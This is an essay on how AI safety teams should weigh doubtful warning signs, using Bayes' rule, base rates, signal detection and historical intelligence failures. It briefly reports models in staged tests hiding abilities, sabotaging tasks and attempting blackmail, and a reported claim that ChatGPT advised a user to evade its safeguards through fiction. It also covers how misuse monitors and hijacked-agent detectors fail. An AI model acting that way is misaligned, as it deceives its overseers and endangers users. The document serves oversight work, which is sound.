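# How AI safety teams should weigh warning signs that look low in credibility

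## What makes a warning sign look low in credibility?

AI companies employ safety teams to watch for signs that their systems or users may cause serious harm. Many of these signs look doubtful at first, and dismissing one is occasionally a terrible mistake. In January 1941 a fellow diplomat told the American embassy in Tokyo that Japan planned a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, although the plan "seemed fantastic" to him. The ambassador, Joseph Grew, relayed the rumour in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1941), and officials in Washington discounted it. In June 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned a user whose account its systems had flagged for possible violence, but decided against telling the police. Eight months later that user allegedly killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight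 Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

Most signs of this kind come to nothing. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists fictional, historical, political and personal reasons among the ordinary ones people have for talking to chatbots about violence. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so a monitor that wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 of them would still give reviewers thousands of false alarms to check. People are also more likely to remember rumours that came true, such as the one about Pearl Harbor, than the rumours of 1941 that proved false.

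### Misalignment and misuse

*Misalignment* means an AI system pursuing goals, or acting in ways, that its developers did not intend. A trivial example, from the Washington think tank CSIS's primer *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, is a model (the trained program inside a chatbot) that tells someone to walk to the car wash to avoid the traffic. A worrying example is a model that gives its user false information to advance a goal it picked up in training.

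The primer traces the problem to how developers build models. They first train a model to imitate a huge amount of human writing, which includes cheating and deceit. Then they reward the answers that seem most helpful, which may reward the wrong thing, such as a confident reply to a question the model cannot answer. In staged tests, researchers have seen models hide their abilities, sabotage tasks and attempt blackmail. No study the primer covers has shown that a model in public use has a lasting aim of harming people or escaping control.

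*Misuse* means a person using an AI system to cause harm, even if the system works exactly as its developers built it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators typed requests into ChatGPT by hand and also used an automated chatbot.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes four kinds of harm but concentrates on two, misuse and misalignment. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.) The other two are mistakes and "structural" risks, a broad class of harms that often each need their own remedy. Mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary engineering practices such as testing do much to prevent them. When there is an adversary, a reassuring appearance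 is weaker evidence of safety. A user who plans harm has good reason to say his question is research for a novel, and a sufficiently capable misaligned model might behave well whenever it detects a test.

A safety team cannot ignore either misalignment or misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that the two dangers are in tension, since an AI system that faithfully does what people want is also a better tool for people who want something catastrophic. They think many current techniques against misalignment plausibly increase the risk of misuse, but they see no reason in principle why every technique must.

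### Who looks for signs, and where the signs come from

A *warning sign* is an observation or report that may indicate misalignment, misuse or a coming attack. A *low-credibility sign* is a warning sign that looks doubtful because of its source, content or manner, before anyone has checked it. Once someone has looked into a sign and found a joke or a software bug, the doubt rests on evidence and the term no longer applies.

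A safety team's work on misuse resembles triage. At OpenAI, software scans conversations for possible violations of the company's rules, and trained reviewers read the flagged material in context. They may dismiss the flag, escalate the case for deeper investigation or ban the account. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. Staff who work on misalignment mostly run tests, in which they give a model a task, some tools and sometimes a temptation, and study what it does.

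Outside evaluators do some of the testing. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, independent groups examined, among other things, how long the model could work alone, whether it would deceive or undermine its overseers, and how much it could help with cyberattacks. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, such evaluators have mostly worked through external interfaces before a model's release, so they are poorly placed to judge how a company uses and supervises its models internally. That has begun to change. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had started to give a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access like that of its own employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job, a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception,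 manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task.

The signs themselves reach a team by several routes, and each route has its own weakness:

- *Automated monitors* produce most of the volume. They can pick up a pattern of words without capturing what the writer meant by it.
- *Staff testers* know the system well, but sometimes all they have to report is that something feels off.
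- *Users* meet the model in situations that no tester thought of. They cannot see inside it, and some of them are joking.
- *Outside researchers* may have all the skill and very little of the access.
- *The press* can bring out what a company has kept to itself, often without showing how it knows.

A warning sign can look low in credibility because outsiders can't assess its sources. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) describes a *Mother Jones* article that reported ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. If true, that would be a sign of both misuse and misalignment. But the magazine did not describe its sources, so outsiders could not judge how reliable they were.

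A *false alarm* is a sign that the team treats as real when there was no danger. A *miss* is a real danger whose sign the team ignored or never noticed. With the same monitors and reviewers, a team that reacts more readily will have fewer misses but more false alarms. The team also hears about its false alarms much sooner, because a novelist who wrongly loses her account will appeal. A miss may come to light only after someone has been hurt and an investigator has reviewed the records, and many misses are presumably never discovered.

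### Three reasons for doubt

Sometimes a sign looks doubtful because it is *anomalous*, meaning that no accepted explanation fits it. Suppose that two copies of a model, running on separate, unconnected machines, both begin to end their log files with the same eleven meaningless characters. The engineer who reports this cannot say what it is a sign of, and her colleagues will answer that it is probably a bug in the logging software. They will probably be right, but the lack of an explanation is a weaker reason to dismiss a sign about an AI model than one about a bridge, because people understand models much less well. CSIS notes that the researchers who run the staged tests cannot fully explain why the worrying behaviours emerge.

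A warning sign can also look low in credibility because it is melodramatic and reads like fiction. Suppose a model working through a hotel's invoices writes, "The doors are counted. Soon they will sleep, and I will not," and then gives a correct subtotal. There is a good reason to discount the line, since human writing contains many stories about murderous computers and a model trained on it can produce such a line without meaning anything by it. But a model that did mean it would have learned its phrasing from the same stories, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the wording alone. Checking what the model has been doing with the hotel's accounts might help.

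An *amateurish* sign is one whose source or author seems unskilled. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he is going to "shut off the water" to a town, but misspells the town's name and asks what a valve is for. His mistakes are decent evidence that he would fail if he tried today, but much weaker evidence about whether he means it, and the chatbot might supply some of the skill he lacks. People who report trouble meet the same doubt. Reviewers tend to give low priority to a complaint that arrives as a blurry screenshot with three exclamation marks, regardless of what the screenshot shows.

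A single warning sign can raise all of these doubts at once, and it will then seem almost not worth attention. But the doubts don't simply add up, because they can share a cause. Odd content, a theatrical tone and bad spelling may all come from one frightened person describing a real event badly.

### Source, content and manner

Intelligence services have long judged a report's source separately from its content. *Source reliability* is how often a source has been right and how well placed it is to know. *Information credibility* is how well a report's content fits other evidence, regardless of its source. Analysts using the Admiralty Code give the source a letter and the information a number, with A1 as the best grade. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe the code as widely used in defence and security since the 1940s. An excellent source with an improbable story gets A5, and a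 known liar whose story other sources confirm gets E1.

The code also has a grade F for sources whose reliability nobody can yet judge, and a grade 6 for information whose truth nobody can yet judge. A first-time correspondent who writes to an AI company about something strange is an F, because they have no record. They are easily mistaken for an E, a source whose bad record has proved them unworthy of confidence. An anomaly that resembles nothing seen before is a 6 for the same reason, and can likewise be mistaken for a 5, "improbable".

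In practice, analysts struggle to grade a source and its information separately. They mostly assign matching grades, letting the source's grade influence the information's. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker, in *From Unreliable Sources*, repeats a finding that most sources get a B2, which protects the analyst because it looks trustworthy without looking gullible. This habit is a problem for low-credibility signs because the interesting ones often call for mismatched grades, as when a careful tester reports something unbelievable or a braggart's story checks out. In one case from OpenAI, investigators did not need to trust a user to check the tactics the user had described to ChatGPT. They searched public sources and found online activity consistent with some of those tactics.

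The third factor is a report's *manner*, which covers its spelling, tone, layout and drama. The code has no scale for manner, so an assessor's reaction to it tends to affect one of the other two grades. Some researchers have wanted to grade it explicitly. Tucker discusses a 2014 proposal to grade Twitter accounts as intelligence sources by their number of followers, the look of their avatars and their grammatical mistakes, among other features. He objects that such a scheme would give high marks to articulate, influential conspiracy theories. This is a strong objection, and the scheme would also mark down an accurate witness who writes badly. Manner may still carry information in a particular case, such as when someone's writing suddenly changes, but an assessor should be able to explain why it is informative.

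### Believing, checking and acting

A safety team must decide what to check and what to do, as well as what to believe, and the answers can differ for the same sign. A sign the team doesn't believe can still deserve a check if checking takes little effort and the danger would be grave if the sign were true. Grew's informant did not find the Pearl Harbor plan plausible, but he sensibly passed the rumour on because he had heard it from many people.

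An engineer might spend an hour in the logs looking into the eleven stray characters, while fully expecting to find a bug. The model with the hotel invoices calls for slightly more, so someone could suspend its access to payments for the afternoon and read back through its work. That would cause little disruption and be easy to undo. In the case of the man and the water supply, a reviewer would start by reading the rest of his conversations. Nothing he has said so far would justify sending the police to his door, but the reviewer shouldn't close the file without reading it.

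The more an action could harm the user, the more evidence it needs. Human review exposes a private conversation to a stranger. A ban takes away a service, though the user can appeal, and a call to the police may do lasting harm to an innocent person. OpenAI applied different thresholds to these actions when it handled the Tumbler Ridge account. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained that reviewers had seen enough for a ban but had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that a police referral then required. She added that the company would now refer the same account to the police under its revised criteria, which means that what reviewers saw in June 2025 is now enough for a referral.

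Reviewers have limited time, and a company that investigated every dark remark in depth would be running a surveillance service. But a report too weak to justify a check today can still be worth keeping. Tucker imagines an analyst who asks a source for a seven-digit code. The source doesn't remember it and blurts out a guess, which is worthless on its own. Then a second source, who has had no contact with the first, blurts out the same seven digits. The chance of two random guesses matching is one in ten million, so once the analyst has ruled out other explanations, such as both sources reciting a local taxi firm's number, the two reports together are good evidence. She can notice the match only because she kept the first guess.

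Believing a warning sign, checking it and acting on it may also fall to different people. An outside evaluator can form a view of a model and, with enough access, test it, but only the company can restrict or withdraw the model. The evaluator's own reliability then matters too. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, calls for AI companies not to own the evaluators they take in and not to make any payment depend on the findings. GovAI researchers add that the two sides need a clear escalation process, so that a worried evaluator knows whom to tell.

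## How far should a doubtful sign change beliefs and decisions?

How much a doubtful sign should change a belief depends on how likely the danger was beforehand, and on how much more often such signs appear when the danger is real than when it isn't. Whether to act on the sign also depends on how harmful it would be to respond to a false alarm or to ignore a real danger.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem from the eighteenth century, gives the size of the change in belief. It is simplest with odds. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a sign is if the danger is real than if it is not. Multiplying by it turns the odds before the sign (the prior odds) into the odds after it (the posterior odds):

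posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a company puts the chance that its new model is secretly copying customers' files at 1 in 1,000. A user then writes in to say that it is. The safety team guesses that such a message is only 20 times more likely if the copying is real, because a few people would send one anyway out of mischief or confusion. The message therefore raises the odds from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of about 2%. The copying is now almost 20 times more probable than before, but the message is still very probably wrong.

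Then another user reports the same thing. If she has had no contact with the first user and her message has the same likelihood ratio, the odds rise to 400 to 999, or about 29%. A third such report would raise the probability to 89%. But if she read the first user's post and passed it on, she would probably have done so whether or not it was true. Her message's likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the probability stays at about 2%. *Corroboration* therefore has to mean support from a source that did not get the report from the first one.

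In *Hume's Abject Failure*, the philosopher of science John Earman shows that enough independent witnesses can bring the probability of an event arbitrarily close to certainty, even if each witness would probably report the event when it hadn't happened. Each witness only has to be more likely, by some fixed margin, to report the event when it did happen. If the witnesses are equally likely to report it either way, even thousands of reports provide no evidence.

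When several reports agree, their independence is usually the weak point. Earman discusses the many Americans who believe aliens abducted them and who draw similar pictures of their captors. He takes the similarity as evidence that they have seen the same television programmes. If ten users report that a chatbot begged them to set it free, a reviewer should find out whether they all copied their prompt from the same viral post.

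The team's figure of 20 is largely a guess. For common problems, a company can look up how often past reports proved right, but for rare dangers there may be no record. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, points out that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' judgement. When doing nothing is one of the options, they can't avoid the choice by refusing to estimate. A rough guess is also good enough for many purposes. It hardly matters whether the ratio is 20 or 25. If the team can't decide between 2 and 200, it has learned what it needs to find out.

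### Tone and implausible content

A melodramatic tone should lower a report's probability only if it is more common in false reports than in true ones. Suppose 30% of false reports are melodramatic, but only 10% of true ones. The tone then has a likelihood ratio of one third, which lowers the 2% probability for the copied files to about 0.7%. If 30% of true reports are also melodramatic, the ratio is 1 and the reviewer should ignore the tone. It isn't obvious which case is closer to the truth, because people who have found something frightening often sound alarmed.

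To learn from experience whether a melodramatic tone makes a report less likely to be true, a reviewer has to compare melodramatic reports with calm ones. If she remembers only that 99 of the last 100 melodramatic reports were false, she may wrongly distrust the tone, since 99 of the last 100 calm reports may have been false too. She may also have seen too few true reports of either kind to make the comparison.

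Implausible content raises a different problem, because it is easy to count twice. The team began at 1 in 1,000 because the model is unlikely to copy itself secretly. Suppose a reviewer trusts the message less because the story is hard to believe, and cuts its likelihood ratio from 20 to 2. She gets 0.2% instead of 2%, but she has counted the story's implausibility in both the prior and the ratio. The content should affect the ratio only if it gives her new information about the source, as it would if she knew that pranksters are particularly fond of this story.

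### Hume's argument and Price's reply

In "Of Miracles" (1748), the philosopher David Hume considered what to do when someone says he saw a dead man restored to life. In our experience, the dead stay dead without exception, while witnesses lie and make mistakes fairly often. Hume therefore asked which would be the greater miracle, that the event happened or that the testimony was false, and resolved to "always reject the greater miracle". An engineer reasons in much the same way when she doubts a user's report of strange model behavior because users get confused every day and models never behave that way.

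Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, thought Hume's rule was a mistake. Price prepared Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication after Bayes died, and Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, argues that he did so partly to refute Hume. In a dissertation of 1767, Price imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three, even about uncommon events such as the birth of triplets. If an issue carried nine such stories, readers following Hume's rule would reject them all, because triplets are rarer than newspaper errors, yet six of the stories would be true. Price also pointed out that any particular lottery result is very improbable beforehand, but everyone sensibly believes an ordinary report of it.

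Earman's arithmetic supports Price on lotteries. Suppose a witness misreports the winning ticket one time in ten and is equally likely to name any of the wrong numbers. If she says ticket 79 won, the probability that it did is 90%, however many tickets there were. With 1,000 tickets, the odds against 79 winning were 999 to 1, but a mistaken witness would have had only a 1 in 999 chance of naming 79, which cancels out those odds.

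Suppose the same witness watches someone draw a ball from an urn with one white ball and 999 black ones, and says it was white. The chance that she is right is only 1 in 112. Every mistake about a black ball produces the same report, "white", so her likelihood ratio is just 9 (90% divided by 10%), compared with 8,991 in the lottery. Price wrongly believed that his argument also covered draws like this one.

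In the 1768 edition, Hume softened one of his strongest statements, changing the claim that no testimony for a miracle could ever amount to a probability to the claim that none ever had. Earman thinks Price may have prompted the change but that the evidence is unclear. Millican (2025) notes in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* that philosophers still disagree about how good Hume's argument is. For a safety team, though, the useful question is whether a report is more like the lottery or the urn.

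"Your model is dangerous" is like the urn, because every joker and every confused user will make the same accusation. A message saying that the model sent $3,117 to an account ending in 4471 at 2:14 on Tuesday morning could be like the lottery, but only once somebody has checked it. Anyone who invents a payment can invent an exact amount, and a real payment could have been for any of thousands of other amounts. The exact amount is therefore unlikely whether the story is true or false, and by itself does little to show which it is. If the bank's records then show that payment, and the user had no other way to know about it, coincidence is no longer a serious explanation. Details of this kind helped American analysts pick out true reports of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

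Price also understood that some details are tempting to invent. He wrote that people would readily believe that number 1500 was the first drawn in a lottery but would hesitate over number 1, although the two are equally improbable. A liar is more likely to choose the striking number. He also imagined people who have bet that a certain number will be drawn first. They would doubt a report of that number from someone who knew about the bet, but would believe the same report from a stranger who had never heard of it.

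A user who reports blackmail just after reading an article about AI blackmail is like the man who knows about the bet. The engineer who reported the eleven stray characters is more like the stranger, because nobody's idea of a sinister AI includes them. Her colleagues should believe that the characters are there, but the claim that they are a sign of misalignment is separate and has its own prior odds.

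### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

The *base rate* is the share of cases of a given kind in which the danger is real. Suppose that 10 out of 10 million conversations with a chatbot are dangerous, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 9 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a thousand flags will be correct.

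This detector has a likelihood ratio of 900, which makes one of its flags 45 times as strong as the user's message about copied files, but the prior odds are only about one to a million. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) rearranges Bayes' rule to find the likelihood ratio a detector needs for a given share of its flags to be correct. The rows for 10% and 1% below are Pollanen's, and the other two follow from the same formula.

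| Base rate | Ratio needed for 25% of flags to be right | For 50% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 891 |
| 0.1% | 333 | 999 | 8,991 |
| 1 in a million | about 333,000 | about 1 million | about 9 million |

Pollanen studies the software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent crime before trial. At a base rate of 3%, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. Published studies suggest the tools' ratios are between 2 and 6, which would make the label right roughly 6% to 16% of the time. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because it leaves people in the same order, and the same limit applies to human judgement.

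Pollanen also shows, in a simplified model, that closer surveillance can make predictions worse. Heavily policed people collect more arrests and other recorded "risk factors" even if they are harmless, so those records become less useful for telling harmless people from dangerous ones. Similarly, a crime novelist who talks to a chatbot about poison every day could have dozens of flags after a year, and a reviewer who only counts flags will think she is far more dangerous than a man who asked once.

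Security engineers have long known about this problem. Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit the performance of software for detecting computer intrusions. Under assumptions he considered reasonable, the software would provide most of its benefit only once the false-alarm rate was down to around 1 in 100,000, a rate he thought might be unattainable.

Detectors for AI agents can also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that does well on a common measure. Given one hijacked run and one other run, it ranks the hijacked one as more suspicious about 88% of the time. But when only 2% of runs were attacks, and the threshold was low enough to catch 80% of them, the detector raised about 12 false alarms for each real one. If 0.1% of runs were attacks,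 only 4 alerts in 1,000 would be correct. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks, so its results could look much better or worse depending on which harmless cases the testers used. Only one detector in the main comparison, a simple method based on word frequencies, kept more than half its alerts correct when 2% of runs were attacks.

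Companies can't get these figures from an ordinary benchmark, because benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore sets a monitor's threshold using only harmless conversations. This lets a company choose how many harmless users it is willing to flag without knowing how rare misuse is. People still need to check some of the flags to learn what share are actual misuse.

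### When a sign is worth acting on

A sign that is probably false can still justify action. Let *C* be the cost of acting when there is no danger, and *L* the loss that acting prevents when there is one, after subtracting the cost of the action itself. If the probability of danger is *p*, then acting gains *L* with probability *p* and wastes *C* with probability 1 − *p*. It beats doing nothing when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

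*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*. In the copied-files example, suppose that taking the model offline needlessly would lose 1 unit, and that taking it offline in time would prevent a loss of 20. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 4.8%. After one user's message the probability is 2%, so acting at once would lose more than it saves on average. In 1,000 cases like this one, the company would save 20 × 20 = 400 units and lose 980 by taking the model offline needlessly.

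Checking first is much better. Suppose an engineer can investigate for 0.05 units and gets the right answer 95% of the time, whether or not the danger is real. In the same 1,000 cases, she finds 19 of the 20 real dangers and gets a false positive in 49 of the 980 harmless cases. A positive result raises the probability of danger to 19 in 68, or about 28%, which is well above the threshold. A negative result lowers it to about 0.1%, and the team can move on. If the company acts only on positive results, it saves 380 units, wastes 49 and spends 50 on checks, for a net gain of 281.

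With these numbers, checking is worthwhile only if the initial probability is between about 0.5% and 46%. Below that range the team should neither check nor act, and above it the team should act without checking first. Doctors face the same choice when they can withhold treatment, order a test or treat immediately. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives the doctors' two boundaries from the test's reliability and risks and the treatment's benefits and risks.

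The flags from the chatbot detector, at about 0.09% each, fall below the range. Having an engineer look at each one would not be worthwhile for a loss of 20 units, but it would be for a loss of more than about 117 units. A company might therefore sensibly read every flag for a planned massacre and only a sample of the flags for spam. It can also save engineers' time by having software do the first check. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor, built on one of OpenAI's own models, that reviews the coding agents' actions and reasoning and passes suspicious sessions to people.

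The calculation assumes that the check won't repeat the original mistake and that no harm will occur before the check is finished. Either assumption can fail. If a faulty log caused the alarm, an engineer who rereads the same log will wrongly confirm the alarm. If harm might occur before the check is finished, the team can look for a smaller action that is justified at a lower probability of danger, such as cutting off the model's access to customers' files for an hour. If doing this needlessly causes a loss of 0.1 units, and doing it when the danger is real prevents a loss of 20, it is worth doing at any probability above 0.5%.

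### Trading misses for false alarms

*Signal detection theory* describes how an observer decides from uncertain evidence whether something is there. *Beyond detection rate*, a paper about why people's attention lapses, outlines the basic model. Evidence varies in strength along a single line. Real signals produce stronger evidence on average than background noise, but the two overlap. The observer picks a point on the line, called the criterion, and responds to anything beyond it. Some signals fall short of the criterion and become misses, and some noise passes it and becomes false alarms.

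*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* illustrates the same problem with someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work. She looks out of the window and drives if it looks like rain. Driving on a day that stays dry is a false alarm, and cycling on a day when it rains is a miss. If she hates getting wet, she can drive whenever she sees a cloud, which will keep her dry more often but won't make her better at predicting rain.

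Suppose the evidence for signals and for noise follows two bell curves of the same width, with averages two standard deviations apart. If the observer puts the criterion halfway between the averages, she catches 84% of the signals and responds to 16% of the noise. If she lowers it by one standard deviation, she catches 98% of the signals but responds to half the noise. If she sets it one standard deviation above the midpoint, she responds to only 2% of the noise but misses half the signals. The distance between the averages is her *sensitivity*. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains how researchers calculate sensitivity from the rates of hits and false alarms, which lets them measure how well a person can tell signals from noise separately from how readily she says yes.

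Safety teams can confuse changing the criterion for escalation with getting better at telling real problems from false alarms. After a well-publicised miss, a manager may tell reviewers to be more careful, and they will probably respond by escalating more cases. This only lowers the criterion, so reviewers miss fewer real problems but raise more false alarms. To reduce both kinds of error, they need better evidence, such as access to the rest of a user's conversations or a tool that shows which files a model opened.

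Bayes' rule and the action threshold together determine where the criterion should go. The team should act when the posterior odds exceed *C*/*L*, so the evidence needs a likelihood ratio greater than *C*/*L* divided by the prior odds. For the copied files, the minimum ratio is about 50. One user's message has a ratio of 20, which is too low, but two independent messages have a combined ratio of 400, which is easily enough.

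When responding takes little effort and a miss would be terrible, the right criterion produces many false alarms. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this to explain why the body so often overreacts. Suppose that an animal uses 100 calories by running away from a noise and loses 10,000 by failing to run from a lion. If running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%, and waiting until a lion was probable would be a serious mistake. (The formula above gives the same threshold, with *C* = 100 and *L* = 9,900.) Nesse concludes that 99% of the animal's flights will be false alarms. This is true only of noises right at the threshold, and the share would be lower if some noises were stronger evidence of a lion.

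Nesse writes that doctors can usually suppress coughs and fevers safely because these responses are often stronger than a patient needs. Occasionally the result is disastrous, as when too much cough suppression after surgery leads to pneumonia. A company that turns off a noisy alarm takes a similar risk. It will probably come to no harm, so a long run of weeks without an incident is only weak evidence that the decision was right.

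The principle supports only responses that do little harm when they prove needless. Checking a log needlessly wastes a little effort, as a needless sprint does, but calling the police needlessly can do much more harm. The principle also depends on the animal running just as fast from the hundredth noise as from the first.

### Huge stakes and tiny probabilities

As *L* grows, *C*/(*C* + *L*) shrinks towards zero, so the threshold formula seems to let anyone justify any action by describing a large enough disaster. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this problem with a story. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and says he will repay him using magical powers. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger is telling the truth. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. On average that is worth 100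 happy days, and the money in the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over.

Something has clearly gone wrong, but philosophers disagree about what. One reply is that Pascal should have lowered his probability as the promise grew. A liar can make a large promise as easily as a small one, so a bigger promise is no better as evidence and may be worse. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a strict version of this reply, a "leverage penalty" that makes a story less probable in proportion to the number of people whom one person's choice would supposedly affect. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who named the problem, objected that such a penalty might lead people to dismiss a claim of this kind even when it is probable enough to take seriously.

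Another reply is to limit how much any outcome can count. Bostrom's Pascal admits that he has no such limit, and the mugger exploits this. A limit stops the largest promises from working, but if it is high, Pascal will still lose his wallet to a mugger who promises somewhat less.

It might seem simpler to say that the probability is so small that nobody need bother with it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a reason to be careful with that answer. When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, the figure holds only if the expert's argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

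P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

where P(*X* | *A*) means the probability of *X* given *A*. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of disaster if it does. The second term is then one in a million, which is a thousand times larger than the expert's figure. Serious flaws are at least that common. One statistical estimate which Ord and colleagues cite implies that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals give.

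Their main example is particle physics. Before an American collider called RHIC opened, physicists calculated that it had less than two chances in a billion per year of destroying the Earth by creating "strange matter". The calculation took about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, which is far larger than the estimated risk. The safety case did have a gap. It treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although no one would be here to observe the Earth's destruction. Two researchers noticed this gap only after RHIC had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

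Critics worried that CERN's Large Hadron Collider might create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which a physicist put the probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, and objects that the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind that number is far larger. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the danger was large. Ord and colleagues asked for further analysis, but they thought CERN's safety report was stronger than a single calculation because it combined three separate arguments. If black holes did not evaporate as expected, the other two arguments would still give some reason to think the collider was safe.

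This correction matters mainly for very small numbers. A possible flaw might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%, which is a negligible difference. Suppose, however, that an engineer puts the chance that the eleven stray characters are anything worse than a bug at one in a billion. If confident explanations like hers are wrong one time in 100, and the true cause is dangerous in one of every 1,000 of those cases, the probability of danger is about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times higher than she thought, but still too low to justify much more than the hour she has already spent.

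The mugger uses the same point when he rightly reminds Pascal that "we are all fallible". Ord and colleagues considered whether their argument would prohibit everything, even dropping a pencil, since no one can prove that a falling pencil won't destroy the world. They answered that, without any plausible way for the pencil to do so, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. Pascal could similarly reply that, for all he knows, keeping the wallet might please some other magician.

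This reply works less well when the story is realistic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger is a man in a pub who wants Pascal to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it, rather than on claims of magic. Perhaps no reply deals with every version of the problem.

Safety teams rarely need one, because the probabilities they deal with are seldom so small. *Big Bang, Low Bar* describes the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI as a whole as "very far from tiny", and the 2% probability for the user's message about copied files isn't tiny either. A single anonymous email saying that a chatbot will kill everyone on Friday may be an exception. The team can guard against exaggerated claims by estimating *L* from what the chatbot can do and access, rather than from what the email says. If the chatbot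 only answers questions about train times, predicting more deaths doesn't make the email more urgent, but if it controls railway signals, someone should check it before Friday.

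## Why did intelligence services dismiss warnings that proved right?

An intelligence officer who hears a rumour of a surprise attack has much the same problem as a safety team with a doubtful report. Governments investigated some of the worst intelligence failures, so the reasons officers gave for not believing a warning are often on public record.

### Pearl Harbor

On 27 January 1941, Joseph Grew sent a two-sentence cable from Tokyo reporting a rumour that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor with everything it had if there was "trouble" with the United States. Five days later, the Navy forwarded the rumour to the commander of the Pacific Fleet and identified Peru's minister in Tokyo as the diplomat who had passed it on. In *Rumored Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor*, James and McCollum (1941) told the commander that naval intelligence placed "no credence" in the rumours because, judging by where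 Japan's forces were and what they were doing, no attack appeared "imminent or planned for in the foreseeable future".

The reason supports only half of that conclusion. Ship positions are good evidence about whether an attack will come next week, but poor evidence about whether an admiral has begun to plan one for next winter. The rumour described a plan for a future crisis. Japanese ships would have been in their usual places whether or not the plan existed, so their positions had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto was already working on the attack by then.

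Nobody has established whether the rumour came from a real leak or was a lucky guess. *Building a Case for the Original "Alleged" Rumor* compiles the rival accounts, which differ on whom the Peruvian minister told and where he got the news. The historian Gordon Prange wrote that the minister told Edward Crocker, the embassy's first secretary. John Toland wrote in a 1982 book that the minister told Max Bishop, the third secretary, whispering the news in a bank lobby and crediting his own intelligence sources. Grew, in his 1944 memoir, mentioned only "a lot of talk around town". If the rumour was only town talk, the minister could have heard it from many people without any of them knowing anything.

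The warning may well have been a guess. The idea of attacking Pearl Harbor was not a secret, and a guest at a dinner party in Tokyo could have thought of it just as American officers had. Copple (2024) points out in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that American war games had begun with Japanese carrier aircraft attacking Pearl Harbor. In December 1940, the admiral in charge of naval forces in Hawaii had warned that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike there.

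The website that hosts the compilation also promotes a later affidavit by a man named Schuler. A sworn statement about a rumour that has since become famous is weak evidence unless something written before the attack supports it, and Bishop's story has the same weakness. If the rumour was only a guess, naval intelligence may have been right to give it little weight and unlucky that it proved true.

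### Signals and noise

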